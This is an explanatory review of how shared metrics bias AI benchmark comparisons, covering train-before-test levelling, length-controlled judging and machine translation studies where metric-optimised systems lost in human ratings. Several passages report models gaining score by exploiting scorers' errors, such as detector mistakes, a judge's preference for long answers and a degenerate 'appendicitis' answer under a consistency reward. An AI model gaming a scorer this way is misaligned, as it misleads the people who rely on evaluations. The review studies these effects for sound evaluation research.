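Defenders of researchers' own tests reply that a broad test may contain very little of what a programme teaches, so a small effect could mean that the test is insensitive, not that pupils learned nothing. Slavin and Madden describe the same dilemma with a biology course in which pupils repeat famous experiments, such as Pasteur's on spontaneous generation. A test about those experiments would obviously favour the course, but a general science test might not measure what the pupils had learned.

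This effect can be large. Suppose a programme on fractions raises a pupil's chance of answering a fractions question correctly from 50% to 70%. On a test with 20 fractions questions, the average pupil gains 4 marks. On a general mathematics test with 20 questions, of which two are about fractions, the same pupil gains 0.4 marks. If marks on both tests have a standard deviation of 4, the effect sizes are 1.0 and 0.1. A trial needs about 16 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger effect at the usual 5% significance level, and nearly 1,600 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the smaller one.

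This makes the near-zero averages on independent tests ambiguous. Wolf and Harbatkin's finding that the two kinds of test have little in common fits the objection well, since a programme can improve one skill without improving another. But broad tests do sometimes detect gains. In one of the reading studies in Slavin and Madden's sample, the Early Intervention in Reading programme had an effect of +0.47 on the Gates-MacGinitie, a standardised reading test, and effects of +0.80 and +1.39 on two treatment-inherent measures. The objection also cannot explain why Daisy Quest did worse than a teacher, since the tests in that trial closely matched Daisy Quest's content.

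A broad test can also favour the control condition. A second summary by EdCentral notes that an outcome measure can align too closely with either the treatment or the control condition. If ordinary lessons prepare pupils for a state examination and a new programme spends that time on something else, the examination favours ordinary lessons. The outcome therefore needs to be independent of both the new method and the one it is compared with.

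Reporting the two kinds of result separately resolves much of this problem. If a programme fails on the test of its own content, its developers cannot blame an insensitive test. If it succeeds on that test but shows no effect on the broad one, readers know that pupils learned the new material without a measurable loss elsewhere, and can decide whether that material is worth learning. Slavin and Madden accept this practice for individual studies but object to averaging the two results in a review, which hides the distinction from schools.

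Separate results still don't show whether no effect on the broad test means the learning was useless or the test missed it, but a later test sometimes can. Some trials taught kindergarten children to recognise the sounds in words before the control group had any such lessons, then tested both groups' reading in first and second grade. By the end of first grade, everyone had learned to read, so the reading tests were fair to both groups and could show whether the early lessons had helped.

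### Applying the argument to trained models

The distinction between new content and new teaching methods has a close parallel in AI training, where a reward resembles a curriculum and a training algorithm resembles a teaching method. If researchers train the same image model on GenEval with two algorithms, GenEval is a reasonable test of which algorithm learns the task better, although one may simply be better at exploiting the detector's errors. If they compare either version with GPT-4o, GenEval becomes a treatment-inherent test. Whether a metric is shared therefore depends on which models researchers compare, as with the tests in the Daisy Quest trial.

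The problem is in one respect worse for AI, because a model can raise its score through the scorer's mistakes without learning anything useful. A pupil who does well on the Latin test does know some Latin, so the gain is real even if it is narrow. The size of the gap in schools is a poor guide to its size for models, so nobody can correct a GenEval score by subtracting a figure from education research.

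Comparisons of AI training methods can also report outcomes separately. Shen and colleagues did this by showing each inpainting model's score on its own training metric beside GPT-4's rating. Averaging a benchmark that matches one method's training objective with other benchmarks repeats the mistake of averaging Latin with English vocabulary scores.

The objection about insensitive tests also applies here. A model that has learned to draw the right number of objects may gain almost nothing in a general vote on picture quality, because few prompts ask for a particular number. That result would not show that its GenEval gain was false. A better check would test the same skill with a different scorer, for example by asking people to count the objects in the pictures, with enough ratings to detect a difference of the expected size. This would measure what the model had learned without rewarding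 it for fitting GenEval's detector.

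## The view that the advantage can be levelled or corrected

A researcher who cannot find an independent measure may still be able to remove the unfair part of the shared one. In the equation for the measured gap, that part is the gap in error, E(A) − E(B). Levelling gives every model the same preparation for the test, so that any advantage from preparation cancels. Correction leaves the models unchanged, estimates how much of a score comes from the advantage and subtracts that amount.

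### Giving every model the same preparation

The best-known case of levelling concerns old and new language models. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as assistants. It used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models trained after November 2023 scored much higher than older models trained with the same amount of computation.

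Developers might have become better at training models, but they had also begun to use what they knew about the tests. Qwen's developers mixed instructions and answers into the pretraining data, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to look like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data partly by checking which mixture raised benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. They consider it legitimate, unlike training on the test questions themselves, but argue that it makes scores hard to compare.

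They measured the newer models' lead with a regression:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used to train it, r is the accuracy of random guessing and ε is noise. An older model's accuracy stays at r until log C passes the threshold c, and then improves at rate α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal computation.

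They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data and fitted the regression again. The data were about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. This procedure later became known as train-before-test.

To check it, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created an advantage on purpose. They fine-tuned a copy of each of the larger of the older models on the task and compared the copies with the originals. Then they fine-tuned both groups again. The table shows the gap in percentage points.

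| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer and older models, after identical fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without task training | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, after further identical fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0.6 |

None of the gaps that remained after levelling was statistically significant. The deliberate advantage was about as large as the natural one, and the same treatment removed both. Removing the deliberate advantage was an easy test of the method, because the researchers had created that advantage with the same data they used to remove it. In a second check that avoided this problem, they trained a classifier to guess whether a model was old or new from only its computation and its GSM8K score. The classifier was right 74% of the time before the older models went through task training and 53% of the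 time, close to chance, afterwards.

### The same questions in a different format

Newer models might also have led because test questions had leaked into their training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues examined this with two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. Researchers usually score these by cloze evaluation, taking as the model's choice whichever answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. MMLU instead lists the answers and asks for a letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote both benchmarks in the MMLU format without changing the questions.

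| Gap between newer and older models, in points | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after identical fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Changing MMLU the opposite way, from multiple choice to cloze, shrank the gap from 6.8 points to 0.8. A model that had memorised the answers should have led in both formats, so most of the lead probably came from practice at picking answer letters. Slavin and Madden would call the multiple-choice version treatment-inherent, because only one group had practised that format.

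Levelling worked less well when the preparation did not match the test. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten possible answers per question, the newer models' lead fell only from 3.6 points to 2.4 and remained significant. The fine-tuning questions mostly had four possible answers. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro down to four answers per question, levelling reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. A significant lead of 1.3 points also remained on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark. A gap that remains after levelling is hard to interpret, because it could mean that one model is better or that the preparation was unsuitable.

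### Whether levelled rankings agree with each other

If differences in preparation distort benchmark scores, removing those differences should make model rankings more consistent across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training data, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

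They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. For two rankings of the same models, τ is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Levelling raised the average τ between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76. Without ties, this means two benchmarks agreed, on average, on about 76% of model pairs before levelling and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had agreed only moderately at first, with a τ of 0.55, and levelling raised this to 0.84.

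Agreement alone does not show that the new rankings are right. Heavy fine-tuning could erase most differences between models except size, and the rankings would then agree on every benchmark because they all reflected size. To address this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each base model, before any fine-tuning, predicted text written in 2025, after every model in the study had been released. That ranking agreed with the levelled benchmark rankings at an average τ of 0.78, so fine-tuning seems to have uncovered a difference that was already there. This evidence is not conclusive, because larger models usually predict text better too. For models with later training as assistants, the agreement was only 0.51.

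### Levelling without a training set

Fine-tuning needs suitable data, and many benchmarks no longer come with a training set. The result also depends heavily on which data is used. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

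One proposal is to level the advantage by training the model on the test questions with reinforcement learning, without using their answers. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer to learn the format. It then answers each test question 32 times and is rewarded for the answers that match the most common one.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in 12 of 32 attempts and no wrong answer more than five times. The most common answer is correct, so training raises the model's accuracy on that problem from 38% towards 100%. If the most common answer is wrong, training reinforces the mistake, which is why the first stage matters. When Wang and Heckel skipped it on a test of medical diagnosis, one model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, because the reward depended only on whether its answers matched each other.

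In their main result, on methods for improving mathematical reasoning, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by an average of 27 points before levelling and by almost nothing afterwards. Results for a smaller Llama model show that the change came mainly from gains in the base version. Its MATH500 score rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, while the score of a version already trained by reinforcement learning went from 50.0% to 46.3%. Wang and Heckel took the scores before levelling from the original papers and measured the levelled scores themselves, so differences in how each group ran the test may account for part of the change.

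Training on test questions could also have inflated the levelled scores. Wang and Heckel checked this by training on half of MATH500 and testing on the other half, and accuracy was nearly the same on both. Their method is also faster than ordinary fine-tuning, taking 6.6 times as long as a plain test on GSM8K, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning. The method doesn't suit programming, because two correct programs can look quite different, so a majority vote is little help in identifying which ones work.

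### What levelling measures

Levelling measures how well a model can do after extra training, but most people use a model as released. A base model that scores 0.6% is no use to them, whatever it might score after further training. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend reporting both results. They argue that levelled scores are useful to developers who plan to adapt a model, because the best model before adaptation may not be the best one afterwards.

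When training methods are being compared, levelling can also repeat the training under study. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are artefacts of familiarity with the task. Their result is also consistent with the original training having improved the model, and levelling having then given the base model much the same improvement. In either case, a cheap procedure on the test questions can match most of what the more elaborate methods achieved. Even after levelling, however, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, stayed ahead of the base model.

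These studies used questions with fixed correct answers. GenEval is a harder case, because its scorer makes mistakes. If every image model trained on it, the highest score might go to the model that best exploited those mistakes, so levelling would make the comparison fair but would not make the metric accurate. Levelling also requires access to every model, and some commercial developers do not easily allow outsiders to fine-tune theirs. Zhang and colleagues reply that the developers are at fault for this.

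Unequal familiarity is still a problem for recent models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that scores on well-known programming tasks drop when researchers slightly change the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. On a music task in the same paper, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output included all four vocal ranges that a hidden test checked, although the instructions did not mention them. Levelling would not solve this problem, because practice on similar tasks would not give other models that information.

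### Predicting the shared metric from other metrics

Correction does not involve retraining any of the models. Pombal and colleagues developed a method called MintAdjust for machine translation, where systems often use a quality metric to choose their output. Their test case was Tower-v2, which used minimum Bayes risk decoding. It produced many translations of each sentence and chose the one that the metric COMET rated most similar, on average, to the others. COMET scores for the chosen translations are therefore likely to be too high.

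MintAdjust relies on the fact that translation metrics normally rise and fall together in a predictable way. It has three steps:

1. Collect translations from a system that did not use COMET to choose them, and score each one with COMET and with several other metrics.
2. Train a regression model to predict the COMET score of a translation from its other scores. Pombal and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of 1,000 small decision trees.
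3. Score the translations of the systems under comparison with the other metrics only, and use the predicted COMET score in place of the real one.

Suppose one of Tower-v2's translations has a COMET score of 90, but its scores on other metrics are typical of translations with a COMET score of 86. The corrected score is 86, because only COMET supports the extra four points.

Pombal and colleagues tried this on data from WMT24, a 2024 translation competition, which covered 11 language pairs and included human ratings. Tower-v2 came first in every language pair on automatic metrics, but not in the human ratings. They compared MintAdjust with AutoRank, the method the organisers used for their preliminary ranking. AutoRank puts each metric's average scores for the systems on a common scale and then averages across metrics. Pombal and colleagues also tried a version that does this for each translation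 separately.

The results below use soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how confidently one system can be ranked above another using a metric and using human ratings. A score of 1 means the two confidence levels match exactly. Every pair includes Tower-v2, and the strong rivals are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Ranking method | All rivals | Strong rivals |
|---|---|---|
| COMET without correction | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
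| AutoRank | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| AutoRank for each translation | 0.8190 | 0.6757 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MintAdjust was the most accurate in both columns, but its improvement over uncorrected COMET was negligible across all rivals and small among the strong ones, where the result is based on only 32 pairs of systems. Its lead over AutoRank looks larger mainly because AutoRank did worse than the biased metric it was supposed to improve on.

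MintAdjust did better with different inputs. When it used only metrics that compare a translation with a human-written one, and learned from all the other systems in the competition, it reached 0.866, against 0.834 for AutoRank with the same metrics. But this was the best of 18 variants on the same test data, so some of the gain may be luck.

The correction works only if the other metrics do not share COMET's errors, and Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that these metrics share some. They hope that a large set of metrics will dilute the bias, but the earlier example with 16 candidates shows why it may not. In that example, best-of-16 selection raised true quality by 1.25 and a rival method raised it by 1.50. Suppose a researcher predicts the shared metric M from two other metrics. The first has errors that correlate at 0.5 with M's, and the second has errors unrelated to either. A linear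 regression fitted to unselected outputs gives the first a weight of 0.67 and the second only 0.17, because a metric that shares M's errors predicts M better. The corrected gains are then 1.46 for selection and 1.25 for the rival. The correction removes most of the inflation in selection's original gain of 2.50 but still ranks the worse method first.

### Removing the effect of answer length

Other corrections target a single known bias. AlpacaEval, a 2023 chatbot test, used GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and reported how often the model won. The judge preferred long answers. When researchers told the baseline model to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers, and when they told it to give as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. A developer could therefore raise a model's ranking by training it to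 write more.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's past verdicts:

probability of a win = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term is the difference in strength between the two models, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term grows with the difference in length but flattens out, so a very long answer gains little over a long one. After fitting all three, they set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. If a model's length term is 0.6 and the other terms add up to zero, its win rate is 65% before the correction and 50% after it.

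With the length correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when researchers changed the instructions about length. The correlation between the model ranking and Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Several open models trained on preference data dropped in the ranking. One that also used best-of-16 selection fell eight places, as one would expect if it had benefited from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

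Correcting for length created a new way to inflate the win rate. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness, and the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length terms reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

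Current rankings extend this approach to human votes and to more features. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to the regression that produces Arena's ratings. This moved GPT-4o-mini below most leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), Arena has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar ranking that also adjusts for loading time, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies the method to a French site.

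### Biases that a correction misses

A regression can remove only the effects of the features included in it. The first version of LMArena's regression left out emojis and emotional tone, and *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes adding them after newer models had become more expressive. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that style affected language-model judges more than the order of the answers did. Three of its five judges preferred longer answers, Claude preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was neutral, so a correction fitted to one judge may be wrong for another. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that controlling for length hardly changed estimates of judges' preference for their own answers, so correcting for length does not remove that preference.

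Defenders can reply that removing one large bias is still an improvement, and that researchers can add features as they discover them. But a correction can also lower the score for real quality improvements. Li and colleagues point out that a step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and better, and their regression would attribute some of that improvement to length.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that in some cases comparisons alone cannot separate quality from bias. Suppose each answer i has a quality qᵢ and a length xᵢ, and a judge adds c points for each unit of length. The judge's verdicts depend only on the total, qᵢ + c·xᵢ. If every quality were higher by d·xᵢ and the bias were c − d, the totals and verdicts would be the same. More comparisons do not help, so the corrected score depends on an assumption, usually that quality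 and length are unrelated.

Correction helped when that assumption was roughly true. For five inexpensive judges with a clear bias toward elaborate answers, it raised the share of the best answers they identified by 20 to 32 points. Correction made the results worse when better answers also tended to be longer. It made little difference with the most capable judges because they had hardly any of this bias.

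The proof applies when each item has one fixed length. On Arena, a model writes many answers of different lengths, so the votes contain some information about the effect of length, although the problem raised by Li and colleagues remains. For fixed items, Xu and colleagues also propose writing the same content at two lengths and having the judge compare both versions with other answers. Any difference between the two versions' results must then come from length. A small set of trusted human labels can also show whether a particular correction helps.

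MintAdjust also requires a system that the shared metric has not influenced. Pombal and colleagues had the ideal one, since they could run Tower-v2 without COMET. Competition organisers usually can't do this with other people's systems. The method did almost as well when it learned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's translations, at 0.8263 compared with 0.8278, so the unaffected system need not be a version of the affected one. But if all the available systems had been trained on COMET-filtered data, the regression would be fitted to inflated scores and would not correct them.

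## Machine translation: rankings by metric and by human raters

In machine translation, researchers can directly check whether a method that scores higher on a shared metric also translates better, because the field has long paid bilingual readers to judge the same outputs that its metrics score. If training or selecting on a metric improves translations, readers should find fewer errors. Readers did find fewer errors in some experiments, but in others they saw no improvement even though the metric score rose.

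### How translation metrics work

Lexical metrics such as BLEU compare the wording of a translation with that of a human-written reference. chrF counts shared sequences of characters instead of words, so a word with the right stem but the wrong ending still earns some credit. A correct translation that uses different words from the reference scores poorly on both.

Neural metrics are models trained on examples to predict human quality scores. COMET and its newer relative XCOMET give higher scores to better translations. Google's MetricX estimates the amount of error, so a lower score is better. Some neural metrics, including the commonly used CometKiwi, score a translation against the source text without a reference translation, which researchers call quality estimation. A translation system can use such a metric while it is running, before a reference exists.

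The simplest method is best-of-n selection, which scores each candidate translation with a quality estimation metric and outputs the one with the highest score. Tower-v2 instead uses minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which compares the candidates with each other using a reference-based metric and outputs the one with the highest average similarity to the rest. Suppose a model produces three translations, and the similarity is 90 between A and B, 80 between B and C, and 60 between A and C. The averages are 75 for A, 85 for B and 70 for C, so the output is B. A translation that resembles many others is probably right, but if most of the candidates share a mistake, MBR decoding can select a translation that contains it.

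### Google's system trained on BLEU

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reports a case where a metric and human ratings diverged. The models were first trained on human translations, then with reinforcement learning that used a close variant of BLEU as the reward. In English-to-French translation, reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating, on a scale from 0 to 6, went from 4.46 to 4.44.

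BLEU was still useful for detecting a large improvement in that experiment. An older system of a different type scored 37.0 on BLEU and 3.87 with the raters, so both measures showed the gain from the new kind of model. They differed only on the small improvement from training on BLEU itself.

### Choosing with one metric and scoring with another

A common precaution is to choose translations with one metric and evaluate them with a different one. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether this is enough. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro produce 128 translations of every sentence in 14 language pairs. They then used each of 17 metrics to pick one translation per sentence, and scored each set of picks with both that metric and the others. A few of the metrics cover only African or Indian languages. Their baseline was greedy decoding,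 in which the model takes the most probable next word at each step, without using a metric.

The table shows averages over all the language pairs for five of the metrics.

| Metric used to choose | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | COMET22 | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 | 26.4 |
| MetricX | 0.66 (shared) | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 | 18.1 |
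| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 (shared) | 85.0 | 50.4 | 18.5 |
| COMET22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 (shared) | 55.3 | 23.2 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 (shared) | 25.8 |
| BLEU | 1.61 | 82.2 | 85.2 | 57.0 | 27.1 (shared) |

On every metric that uses references, the best result came from choosing translations with that same metric. Translations chosen with MetricX kept part of their advantage under XCOMET-XXL, scoring 3.2 points higher although XCOMET-XXL had no role in the choice. Both ways of choosing lowered chrF by about 7 points. Whether MetricX decoding appeared to help therefore depended on the metric used to check it.

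To settle the matter, Kovacs and colleagues had people mark the errors in translations for six of the language pairs, using 400 passages per pair. Translations with more errors, or more serious ones, got higher scores, up to 25. The same rater judged every version of a passage, so that a strict rater could not put one method at a disadvantage.

Human raters did not generally score translations chosen with a single metric higher than those from greedy decoding. Sometimes they scored them significantly lower, as with MetricX from Chinese to English and its quality estimation version from English to Malayalam. Other neural metrics gave both of these sets significantly higher scores than the greedy translations.

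One sentence in the study shows how this happens. A Chinese customer phones to ask whether a parcel has been sent, and the seller answers that it will go out in the afternoon. The greedy translation conveys this a little clumsily. Choosing a translation with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL produced a smoother sentence but wrongly said that the seller didn't have the item in stock. The rater penalized this version 10 points for inaccuracy, while MetricX scored it 0.259, better than the greedy version's 0.659.

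The averages show the same trade-off. In Chinese user reviews, choosing translations with MetricX lowered the penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that choosing by metric used to help because older systems produced awkward translations. Gemini's greedy translations already read well, and the raters preferred them to the professional references, so there was little room to improve fluency.

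The lexical metrics were wrong in the opposite direction. A drop of 7 chrF points would normally indicate a much worse system, but the raters did not find the system much worse. Kovacs and colleagues also used Kendall's τ to compare individual metric scores with human ratings for Chinese-to-English translation. XCOMET-XL reached 0.34 and chrF only 0.04. So chrF shares few of a neural metric's errors, but it is too crude to determine which of two good translations is better.

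There are limits to what this study can establish. All the translations came from one model, and only one person rated each of them.

### Combining metrics

Kovacs and colleagues got better results by combining many metrics to choose a translation. Each metric ranks the 128 candidates, and the system outputs the candidate with the best average rank. The most successful combination mixed neural and lexical metrics, and the raters found it significantly better than greedy decoding. It was the best method in five of the six language pairs.

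The likely reason is that metrics make different mistakes. In the parcel example, CometKiwi and COMET22 both gave the false translation a lower score than the greedy one, so a combination that included them did not choose it. Some of the improvement also appeared on metrics outside the combination. Translations chosen by combinations without any lexical metric scored higher on lexical metrics than those chosen by any single neural metric.

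Combining metrics makes evaluation harder, though. If a system uses nearly every available metric to choose its output, almost none are left for comparing it fairly with another system.

### Where the metrics disagree

Pombal and colleagues examined the same problem sentence by sentence. Before developing the MintAdjust correction, they ran MBR decoding on 20 candidate translations per sentence from a small version of Tower-v2. These are their results for English-to-Chinese translation, where the effect was strongest. BLEURT is another neural metric.

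| Metric used to choose | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| chrF | 43.45 (shared) | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 |
| BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 (shared) | 87.17 | 72.79 | 1.43 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 (shared) | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 (shared) | 1.29 |

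Selecting translations with BLEU did not raise BLEU above the score for greedy decoding. Selecting with COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points. Under the field's usual conversion from metric differences to human preferences, people would prefer a system with that lead more than 90% of the time. That conversion may not apply here, because it comes from systems that had not used the metric, and because selecting with COMET lowered chrF by 3.48 points.

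To find out which sentences caused the disagreement, Pombal and colleagues compared choosing translations with COMET to an improvement made without COMET. This was the step from the 7-billion-parameter Tower-v2 to the 70-billion-parameter version, both with greedy decoding. With the larger model, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When the improvement came from choosing with COMET, they did so for about 63%, and COMET rose while chrF dropped for about a third. Even where chrF stayed level, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average.

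The conflict between the averages therefore came from a minority of sentences. Pombal and colleagues saw the same distortion when they compared COMET with human scores from the 2024 WMT competition, and a weaker form of it in the COMET scores of translations chosen with BLEURT. Language-model judges were also affected. Choosing translations with one such judge, Prometheus 2, raised its own scores for them from 3.54 to 4.06, while both COMET and chrF scores fell.

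Filtering training data with a metric did less damage. Pombal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model four times, each time on 80,000 translation pairs from a pool of 10 million. They chose one set at random and each of the other three with a different quality estimation metric.

| Training data selected by | chrF | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24.36 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
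| CometKiwi | 26.57 | 72.99 (shared) | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| XCOMET | 26.13 | 68.54 | 74.75 (shared) | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 24.04 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 (shared) |

Nearly every score is better with filtered data than with random data, including most scores from metrics not used for filtering. The model trained on CometKiwi's selection beat the one trained on random data on every metric in all four language pairs that Pombal and colleagues tried. So filtering probably produces a better model, though nobody rated these translations by hand. We can't tell from the table which filter is best, because each neural metric gives its highest score to the model trained on its own selection.

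### The 2025 WMT competition

A larger test came from the 2025 competition at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. It had 60 entries, including those the organisers added. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic ranking and a human one.

The automatic ranking, AutoRank, combined five scores for most languages. Three came from the metrics MetricX, XCOMET-XL and CometKiwi-XL, and two came from the language models GPT-4.1 and Command A, which judged the translations with a prompt called GEMBA. Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri.

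Its developers had trained it on close relatives of these metrics. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, give the reward for the reinforcement learning stage:

reward = 0.2 × BLEU + 0.4 × XCOMET + 0.4 × DeepSeek

The last term is a score from the language model DeepSeek-V3. Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) adds that the XCOMET model was the XXL version, that the prompts for DeepSeek-V3 came from GEMBA, and that CometKiwi and GEMBA scores were also used to filter the training data. A second model, trained on the same kind of reward, merged several candidate translations into one. For most languages, none of AutoRank's five scores was exactly the same as the reward, but four were related to something used in training.

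Professional translators and other bilingual annotators then rated the leading systems in 16 language pairs, mostly on a scale from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat or tied with every other system in 14 of them. The table compares it with Shy-hunyuan-MT in six pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best AutoRank, 1, in all six. The human ranks, in brackets, include the professional reference translation as a competitor. A range means the raters' scores could not separate the systems.

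| From English to | AutoRank of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human score of Shy-hunyuan-MT | Human score of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.0 | 88.2 (2–4) | 83.8 (6–11) |
| Czech | 3.4 | 87.1 (2) | 88.7 (1) |
| Estonian | 2.5 | 70.3 (5–6) | 78.8 (2) |
| Icelandic | 1.8 | 63.2 (5) | 77.6 (2) |
| Japanese | 2.5 | 79.9 (8–12) | 85.8 (2–4) |
| Egyptian Arabic | 5.8 | 3.2 (11–16) | 60.6 (4) |

Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a strong system, tying for first place in translation into Italian and Korean. In 10 language pairs, it was the best entry in the category for open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. But the human ratings overturned its lead over much larger models such as Gemini.

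Kocmi and colleagues say that the reward may explain the difference, and note that other systems that used metrics in training or selection also dropped. A competition can't isolate the cause, because the entries differ in many other ways. The result for Egyptian Arabic probably has a separate explanation. Many systems translated into Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, a mistake that quality estimation metrics usually miss because their input doesn't specify the target language. Three other entries, Algharb, Wenyiil and GemTrans, also did well on AutoRank for Egyptian Arabic but scored below 4 with the raters.

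The automatic rankings had consequences before the human rankings appeared. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* came out two months before the findings and presents first place in 30 of 31 language pairs as evidence of state-of-the-art performance. The organisers also used AutoRank to choose which entries people would rate, since they could afford only about 18 per language pair. A good system that had never trained on a metric could have been excluded because rivals that had trained on one ranked above it.

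### When raters do prefer metric-guided translations

Kovacs and colleagues acknowledge that several earlier studies found that people preferred MBR decoding to greedy decoding. Human raters in the 2025 competition also favored a system that used a form of MBR decoding, ranking Algharb first from English to Chinese, ahead of Shy-hunyuan-MT. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Marco Large Translation Model at WMT2025* that Algharb used reinforcement learning as well as MBR decoding.

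Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) found the largest gains with human raters, in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*. They used CometKiwi to choose among up to 1,024 translations from Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. Four bilingual annotators then rated each model's English-to-Japanese translations of 50 passages on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model size (parameters) | Single translation | Best of 1,024 by CometKiwi | Gain |
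|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.71 | 62.24 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.66 | 67.42 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.22 | 69.84 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.14 | 73.02 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.42 | 74.58 | 5.2 |

The human ratings are direct evidence that a higher score on the metric used for selection can mean better translations. The professional reference scored 73.49, slightly less than the largest model's selected output. With 1,024 candidates, the 7-billion-parameter model beat a single translation from the 14-billion-parameter model by 7 points. BLEU scores alone would not have shown this result, because no smaller model ever overtook a larger one on BLEU.

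Two differences may reconcile these gains with the findings of Kovacs and colleagues. The single translations in this experiment were random samples, which are often worse than greedy ones, so selecting by the metric could avoid more bad output. The gains were also much smaller for the strongest models, which fits the suggestion that selection helps most when a model's ordinary output is poor.

Qwen2.5 handles Icelandic badly, and its translations from English into Icelandic often contained stray words in Chinese and other languages. Choosing from more candidates steadily raised every neural metric, while BLEU and chrF fell for all but the largest model. Tan and colleagues conclude that the neural metrics failed to detect the mixture of languages.

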